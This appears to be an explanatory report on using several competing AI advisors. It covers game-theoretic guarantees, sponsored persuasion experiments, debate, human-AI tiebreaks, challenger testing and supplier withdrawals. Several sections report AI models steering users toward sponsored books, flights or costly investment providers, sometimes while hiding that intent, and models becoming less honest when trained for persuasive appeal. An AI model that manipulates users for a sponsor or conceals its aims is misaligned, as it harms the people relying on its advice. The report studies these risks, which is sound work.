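This works only if the companies respond to each other. In another of the paper's examples, a judge earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge convicts by default. The defence lawyer identifies every innocent defendant but presents half of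 the guilty ones as innocent. Even after combining both reports, the judge averages 1.67 instead of 2. A prosecutor who noticed this would reveal the truth and double their expected payoff, from 0.67 to 1.33.

The earlier paper *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition among persuaders can increase or reduce the information people receive, depending on what each persuader can reveal. Collina and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that all the companies' models have the same information. If only maker A knew about a side effect of drug A, maker B could not disclose it for its own gain.

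### Three ways to use the models

The paper proves three guarantees, each under a different assumption about how the user behaves. All three require that the convex-hull condition holds and that companies fix their policies in advance.

| What the user does | Further assumption about information | Guaranteed payoff in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Questions all the models and takes the best action | One perfectly aligned model could show her the best action | Best possible, minus 2ε |
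| Reports her beliefs honestly to all the models and chooses by a smoothed rule | Her information and the models' are substitutes | Best possible, minus 2ε and losses from imprecise estimates and smoothing |
| Evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one | None | What one perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε |

A user who questions all the models might act differently depending on which company becomes honest, because she still hears from the other models. The proof needs the result to be the same whichever company becomes honest. This holds if an honest model can show her exactly which action is best, since nothing the other models add would then change her decision.

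The smoothed rule works when she can only estimate the payoffs. She picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated payoff). With λ = 20 and estimates of 0.5 and 0.3, she would choose the better drug 98% of the time. A small error in the estimates changes these probabilities only slightly, but could reverse her choice if she always picked the action with the highest estimate. Information is a *substitute* if what one side knows becomes less useful once it learns what the other knows, as with two noisy measurements of the same thing.

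This guarantee is of little practical use. With two actions and perfectly matched aims, the paper's formula limits the loss to a quarter of the payoff scale only after more than 10²³ rounds of conversation.

Choosing a single model removes the difficulty. The user hears only from the company she picked, so if any company offers the policy that is best for her, she picks it and acts the same way whichever company offers it. This requires no assumption about information. The benchmark is lower, though, because even a perfectly aligned model may be unable to convey all its information in a short conversation.

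The companies in this game care about what the user does, not about whether she picks their model. For example, a drug maker still profits when a rival's model recommends its drug.

### Do real models meet the condition?

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues fitted a weighted mix of models as closely as possible to a target, then measured the mix's error on questions they had left out of the fitting.

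| Data | Target | Models | Squared error of the best mix, compared with the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (1,000 moral scenarios) | GPT-4.1 mini's ratings with one prompt | GPT-4.1 mini with 100 rephrased prompts | About 52% lower |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | Average human rating | A language model with 100 rephrased prompts | 71–75% lower |
| OpinionQA (US opinion surveys) | Answers of 50 people per survey | Nine language models | Consistently lower |

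The ETHICS test cannot detect a bias that all the models share, because the same model also plays the human. MovieLens is more informative because its target comes from real people. But it uses 100 wordings of one request rather than 100 rival companies, whose commercial aims may all differ from the user's in the same direction. OpinionQA compares separate models with individual people, but a model's survey answers do not show what its supplier wants users to do. All three tests also measure average error, while the theorems require a limit on the error for every action and state.

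The paper suggests that the condition could hold because developers all try to match the user's aims and their errors are random. If so, a simple average of enough models would be close to her aims. For two actions and two states, about 254 independent models would reduce ε to 0.1 with 95% probability. With six models, the same formula guarantees only an ε of 0.65, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. The MovieLens results also count against this explanation, because the simple average did worse than the best single prompt. The best mix gave positive weight to only about 26 of the 100 prompts.

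### A simulated market

The researchers also simulated the game in which the user picks one model, with up to six companies. The simulations used no language models. The companies' aims were invented payoffs or, in one case, the film ratings of people who liked a particular genre.

One of the invented markets shows how competition can proceed step by step. Suppose its three situations are equally likely. In each, the user values the best option at 0.92 and a compromise at 0.78. Every company values the compromise at 0.70. One company, different in each situation, values the user's best option at 0.95, while the others value it at 0.10.

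| Company the user picks | Situations in which it recommends her best option | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Company 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.87 |
| Company 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.92 |

Company 1 starts with the policy it likes most. Company 2 can attract the user by also recommending her best option in situation 2, which raises its payoff from 0.50 to 0.58. Company 3 then does the same for situation 3, raising its payoff from 0.30 to 0.38. Competition succeeds here although no weighted mix of the companies' aims favours the user's best option in all three situations. The convex-hull condition is therefore not necessary, only sufficient.

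In the simulations, the user's payoff never fell below the guaranteed level, as the proof requires, and was often well above it, which shows that the bound is often pessimistic. Adding a second company helped a good deal in most cases. The ICML 2026 version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* reports that competition did not always help when the condition failed.

Markets with a lower misalignment score also gave the user higher payoffs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The score depends only on the user's best actions and the outcomes that occurred in equilibrium. In the market above, the first three companies would get a perfect score because competition between them succeeds, even though their aims do not match the user's.

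### Aims that all the companies share

A weighted average of the companies' aims cannot remove a bias that they all share. Suppose some patients need no drug, and each maker gains a further 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes either drug. If each drug gets half of the needless prescriptions, a maker averages 0.6 from those patients, compared with 0.5 if the doctor leaves them untreated. Neither maker therefore gains by telling her the truth. The weighted average closest to the doctor's aims has an ε of 0.15, so the theorem permits a loss of 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 difference between a right and a wrong decision. Adding more drug makers with the same bias would not help, but adding a health insurer might.

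AI companies could plausibly share aims of this kind. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight. Most recommended it, although it cost about twice as much. If rival airlines sponsor different models, the models' biases may partly cancel, but a common preference for expensive flights would remain.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, could be another shared bias if users reward it. It is not always harmful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a sycophantic chatbot made people's decisions less polarised on average. Competition may also reduce the diversity that the condition requires. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a finding that competing AI models tend towards similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this. Shared factual errors are a separate problem,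 because even a company with perfect aims can pass them on.

### Collusion

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one company changing its policy alone, so companies might do better by acting together. In the original two-drug example, they cannot both gain by hiding information. Each company can secure 0.5 by being honest, and their payoffs never add up to more than 1, so any agreement that hurts the doctor also hurts at least one of the companies. This remains true however often the companies meet. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) uses similar reasoning for persuaders with directly opposed aims.

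Payments between companies can break this protection. Suppose all of maker A's payoffs are four times as large. The convex-hull condition still holds, with a smaller weight on maker A. But maker A now gains 0.4 from keeping the doctor uninformed, while maker B loses only 0.3, so maker A can pay maker B to stay silent. The paper's model leaves out such payments.

Companies with a shared aim may be able to coordinate without an agreement. The best-studied case is raising prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews experiments in which pricing algorithms that learned only from their own results settled on prices above the competitive level. In local German markets with just two petrol retailers, margins rose when both used pricing software, but not when only one did. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related finding, in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that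 together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents.

These studies are about prices, so they are only indirect evidence about collusion over advice. But they suggest that separate ownership is not enough to make companies compete. Theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, which is another reason to want many suppliers with different aims.

### Policies that change after the user has chosen

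The guarantees also assume that each company commits to a policy before the user responds. Without that commitment, maker A could offer an honest model while the doctor evaluates it and then change it to recommend drug A to everyone, which would lower her average payoff from 0.5 to 0.4. Learned weights have the same weakness, because an advisor can earn trust and then abuse it.

Collina and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that training a model is expensive and that its weights stay fixed once the company deploys it. They acknowledge that the assumption may fit less well as AI agents retain more information between conversations. Companies can also change a model's instructions, search tools or sponsors without retraining it.

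A fixed policy can include randomness, but evaluating it then takes more trials. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 shopping questions three times each to several AI services, and the recommended products often changed. They also sent each question to both the public ChatGPT website and the version for software developers. On average, the two answers shared only 12% of their source websites. A company that tests a model through the developer version may therefore be evaluating a different policy from the one its staff will use.

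### One model for many users

A company with many customers may want some of them to be well informed and others not. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can still work if each company can offer every user a separate policy. The guarantee then covers only what all the relevant companies know.

If each company must offer everyone the same policy, an equilibrium can leave all users uninformed. Suppose company 1 earns 1/3 when user 1 makes the right choice and 2/3 when user 2 stays uninformed and picks a safe option. Company 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. Each company earns 2/3 if both stay silent and 1/3 if everyone is told the truth, so both stay silent. Personalised policies remove this conflict, but each user then has to evaluate her own version of every model, because she can learn little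 about it from another customer's good experience.

In the paper's tests on OpinionQA, some groups' opinions were also harder to match with a mix of models than others'. Among political groups, very conservative respondents' opinions were consistently the hardest.

### Users who cannot judge the advice

To pick the best model, the user has to know how useful each one's advice is to her. The doctor usually sees how a patient does on the prescribed drug but not how the same patient would have done on the other one. The lender had the same problem with refused loans. If the user cannot detect biased advice, a company loses nothing by giving it.

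In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles, chosen at random, were sponsored.

| How participants searched | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
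| The same AI, with warnings and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants who noticed no bias counted as having zero accuracy. The five models came from different developers and did not differ significantly in how well they steered people, so switching between them would have offered little protection. Participants were about as likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar whichever system they had used, so the experiment does not show that they got worse books.

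When users reward persuasive advice, competition can make models less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches that would appeal to simulated customers. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, won about 56% of comparisons with its original version, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Real people also preferred the new pitches, in 56% of 925 comparisons. In a similar experiment with social media posts, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for the other model, Qwen3-8B, but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. The direction of the effect is therefore less certain than the paper's warning of a "race to the bottom" suggests.

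Debate between models may help users who cannot check advice themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, so each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates, and AI judges that imitated particular people were right 78.5% of the time. But in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges that researchers had given false beliefs lost 5 to 9 percentage points of accuracy after a debate, while those with accurate beliefs gained 2 to 8. A user who relies on a weaker AI to judge a debate therefore cannot count on the debate to correct that AI's mistakes.

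## How people and organisations use several AI advisors

Most people who consult several models compare the advice with their own opinion and then decide, rather than combining the answers with a formula. The result therefore depends on how they react when the models agree or disagree.

### One, three or five advisors

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Participants answered, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple decision trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote out their reasons.

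On the income task, people were right 70.6% of the time with one AI and 73.7% with three. People also did better with three AIs than with one on the dating task, where the median rose from 64% to 68%, but the number of advisors made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The extra advisors may still have helped, because each group had only about 30 people and the advantage of five AIs on the dating task was nearly significant.

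Agreement among the AIs had a larger effect. The table covers panels of three in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched when the AIs were right: unanimous panel | Split panel | Kept own answer when the AIs were wrong: unanimous panel | Split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
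| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as over-reliance. People abandoned most of their right answers when all three AIs were wrong, but they also corrected more of their wrong ones. On the income task, people who had first disagreed with the panel ended up right 57% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 51% when it was split. Deferring to unanimous panels therefore did no harm on balance, but it would on questions like the expert-level medical ones where 79% of a panel's unanimous answers were wrong.

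When four of the five AIs agreed, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first answers on all three tasks. After a 3–2 vote, accuracy did not improve significantly, and participants became less confident on two of the tasks. By the odds formula for split votes, a 3–2 majority of independent advisors like these would still be right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for participants' first answers overall. But the trees were all trained on the same 500 cases, so their majority was probably right less than 70% of the time.

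### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Someone who sees an AI's advice has to judge the advice as well as the case. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure that removes the need to judge the advice. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

The researchers compared this tiebreak with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets. The datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The tiebreak was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data.

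The reason lies in the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Share of all cases | Final answer right with AI advice | Final answer right with a tiebreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The tiebreak gained about 7.8 points when the AI was right and lost about 4.3 when it was wrong. These rounded figures give a net gain of 3.5 points, somewhat less than the pooled estimate.

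Berger and colleagues also built a model of the difference. Let *p* be a person's accuracy and *q* the AI's. When the two disagree, let *r* be the chance that the person accepts right advice and *w* the chance that they accept wrong advice. If the judgements are independent, the accuracy of each procedure is

- AI advice: *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*qr*
- tiebreak: *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

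The formulas differ only in what happens after a disagreement. With advice, the result then depends on how well the first person can tell good advice from bad, while with a tiebreak it depends on how well the second person can judge the case.

The model uses two measures from signal detection theory. Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*w*), where *z* converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. It is zero when a person cannot tell right advice from wrong. Bias is *c* = −(*z*(*r*) + *z*(*w*))/2, which is positive when a person tends to reject advice. The averages in the table correspond to *r* = 34% and *w* = 20%, so *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* about 0.63. People were only slightly better than chance at recognising good advice, and they rejected too much of it.

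On these averages, the second problem lowered accuracy more. People who were equally poor at telling right advice from wrong, but who accepted 91% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong, would have been right in about 77.5% of cases, compared with 73.5% for people who actually received advice and 77% for the tiebreak. The AI alone was also right 77% of the time, so the tiebreak's appeal depends partly on wanting a person to be responsible for the answer. Berger and colleagues point out that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Someone who accepts nearly all the advice they see provides little oversight, whereas under the tiebreak every final answer is one that at least one person reached unaided.

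The procedure works badly when people are poor judges. In a test with fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives the tiebreak an accuracy of about 69%. In three versions of that test, people who received advice with explanations did better than the tiebreak. Overall, the tiebreak was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons with explained advice.

The researchers in this study simulated the tiebreak by pairing answers that people had given on their own. A real second reader who knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed might behave differently. In this comparison, the tiebreak also uses more human labour than the advice does.

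Another approach is to choose which AI gives the advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes a system that switches between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to be right where they are unsure. The first model is meant to preserve trust so that people listen when they need help. Switching raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI, but that result relies on an assumed model of how people take advice. By design, the method also does not correct mistakes people are confident about.

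### Advice from a chatbot with a favourite

The advisors in these studies were meant to give correct advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) instead gave a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini a product to promote. Investors first chose how much of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same index.

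Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 50 units a period, A left 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 units after fees and B left 44 × 0.97 = 42.7, before any change in the index. For someone investing 100, A left 89.2 and B left 91.2. A was therefore better for the person investing 50 and B for the person investing 100, however the index moved.

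Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The table shows what happened with advice.

| Advisor | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted it | Chose it when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person earning a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
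| Professional advisor earning a commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of investors who chose well by 23.6 percentage points or lowered it by 29.3, depending on its instructions. If it had been equally likely to promote either provider, about 61% of investors would have chosen well, no better than without advice.

Telling investors that the bank had a financial interest did not weaken the effect. A more specific warning might have worked better, since they were not told which provider paid the bank, but "Sponsored" labels helped only a little in the e-book experiment. Skill did little to protect investors either. Among those who put in at least 67 units a period, 87.7% chose well without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse provider.

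Investors could not ask a second chatbot, and most often they sent just one message to the first. A second opinion could have helped a great deal, because GPT-5 mini identified the better provider in 99% of 1,000 trials when Greubel and colleagues asked it to do so without promoting either. Users can protect themselves from a biased instruction by consulting the same model through a separate account. That would not help against a mistake the model learned in training, for which they would need a model that makes different mistakes.

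### Keeping score of every advisor

An organisation that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly can judge its AI advisors from a record rather than from impressions. The record should contain each advisor's forecast, when it was made, the exact model version and instructions, what staff did and what happened. Staff should enter their own forecast before they see the AI's, so that theirs is independent and the record shows what the AI adds.

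An organisation has to record each forecast before it knows the outcome, and it needs a rule for missing forecasts. Suppose the flood AI returns no forecast when a river sensor fails, and that sensors fail mostly in storms. If the office leaves those weeks out, the AI's record will look better than the service it provided. The office can instead count the loss from whatever it did without the forecast against the AI.

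An AI advisor can build a track record even if nobody follows its advice. For example, it can forecast floods, or answer a sample of a help desk's questions without customers seeing the answers. A rival model tested this way is called a *challenger*.

Suppose the current model answers 85% of questions correctly and the challenger 90%. Only the challenger is right on 10% of questions, and only the current model is right on 5%. The desk can run a likelihood-ratio test on these two groups alone:

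1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply it by 4/3 when only the challenger is right and by 2/3 when only the current model is.
3. Switch to the challenger if the score reaches 20.

As before, a challenger that is no better has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the desk checks. With the accuracies above, the challenger should need about 53 questions on which only one model is right, which means about 350 questions in all. At 20 questions a day, that takes two and a half weeks.

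A parallel test cannot show how people react to the advice, because users don't see the challenger's answers. Such a test would have missed the chatbot's effect on investors. Once a challenger has passed, the desk can therefore give it a small random share of real questions before switching completely. If the challenger turns out to be wrong 30% of the time, compared with 10% for the current model, giving it 5% of 1,000 daily questions adds about 10 wrong answers a day. Switching completely would add about 200.

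Each update needs another test. Before switching, the desk can run the old and new versions on a private set of past questions with agreed answers. It should replace some of the questions regularly, or its adjustments will gradually become suited to the test questions rather than to its actual work.

A simple fallback rule such as "never close the barrier" needs no upkeep, but people who serve as the fallback lose practice, as the colonoscopy study suggested. A help desk could keep its staff in practice by having them answer a random 5% of questions without AI, which would also show whether they were getting worse. With the tiebreak, the first reader stays in practice because they judge every case alone.

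### Guidance for banks

Banks have used statistical models for credit and risk decisions for decades, and their supervisors have written rules of good practice for using them. The current American version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on April 17. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

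The guidance recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes and monitoring the model as products, clients and markets change. It mentions benchmarking against other models as one way to assess a model's design. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it, but if the need is urgent they can use it earlier with limits or closer monitoring. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even when the bank cannot see the code or data.

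The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. The term does not refer to a challenger model. A bank could follow all of this and still not know whether its model performs better than the alternative, because validation mainly tests whether the model performs as expected. The guidance does not discuss keeping a fallback in working order.

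Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover chatbots and language models. Banks remain responsible for deciding what controls these tools need. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

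### When a supplier withdraws a model

On the afternoon of June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for all customers that day and kept its other models available. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

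Customers could not have foreseen this from any record of accuracy. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, described it as the first time export controls had been enforced to limit access to an AI model.

The interruption lasted 18 full days. Suppose a help desk had relied on Fable 5 to answer 1,000 questions a day, and its staff could answer only 200 without it. By the end, 14,400 questions would have been waiting. If the desk had kept a second model ready that was wrong 15% of the time instead of 10%, it would have avoided the backlog but given about 900 more wrong answers. A desk that expects one such interruption every 20 years would avoid an average backlog of 720 questions a year, which it can weigh against the cost of keeping the second model.

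The best backup depends on what might fail. In June, an older Anthropic model would have been enough. If the whole company had gone offline, customers would have needed another supplier, but a government can restrict two suppliers at once if both are under its authority. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Customers could not easily judge which models might be restricted next. In October, the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers as one of the open questions.

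A model is harder for its supplier to withdraw once the organisation has downloaded the weights, because it can run without the supplier's servers. The organisation then has to provide the hardware and maintenance itself. Staff need to test any backup with their own instructions and data before they have to rely on it, and parallel scoring already does this.

Customers needed to test the returning model too. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported that Fable 5 would now fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A customer who switched back on July 1 without testing might have received Opus 4.8's work under the name Fable 5.

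### What several advisors cost

Asking every model every question multiplies the fees, but testing only a sample of questions keeps them low. The help desk that tests 20 of its 1,000 daily questions pays for only 2% more answers. Marking the answers often costs more than the fees. If someone needs two minutes to judge each answer, 350 questions with two answers each take about 23 hours. The marker should not know which model wrote which answer.

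The tiebreak uses more staff time because it called in a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It added about 33 judgements and 4.45 right answers per 100 cases, or roughly seven extra judgements for each error avoided. That much extra work is justified for a cancer diagnosis but not for sorting book reviews. The choice of tiebreaker also matters. Berger and colleagues found that people of average skill did 9.7 points better than with AI advice when a strong performer broke the tie, but 3.3 points worse when a weak one did. Senior staff are therefore best used on the disputed cases.

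More advisors can also make it less clear who decided. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether responsibility for the outcome lay with the AI, on a scale from 0 to 6. Average ratings stayed below 2 with one, three or five AIs. But on the income task, participants rated their sense of having decided on their own initiative at 3.1 with three AIs, compared with 3.9 with one and 4.2 with five. These were short online tasks, and nobody's job was at stake. In a real office, the model's supplier, the person who chose it and the person who followed it might each blame the others. The Federal Reserve recommends naming those responsible for each stage of a model's use and watching for conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who check them. With several advisors, someone also has to be responsible for the rule that combines their advice.

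Two AI advisors bought under separate contracts may not be independent, because both could run on the same underlying model or rent computers from the same cloud company. The Federal Reserve's guidance includes shared data, assumptions and methods among the risks that banks should assess across all their models together. A buyer can ask suppliers which model they use and require notice of changes, though a supplier may keep such details secret. The buyer can also compare the products' wrong answers, since two services that nearly always make the same mistakes are poor substitutes for each other. Comparing mistakes would not reveal a shared cloud provider, so the buyer has to ask about that separately or switch one service off for a day and see what still works.
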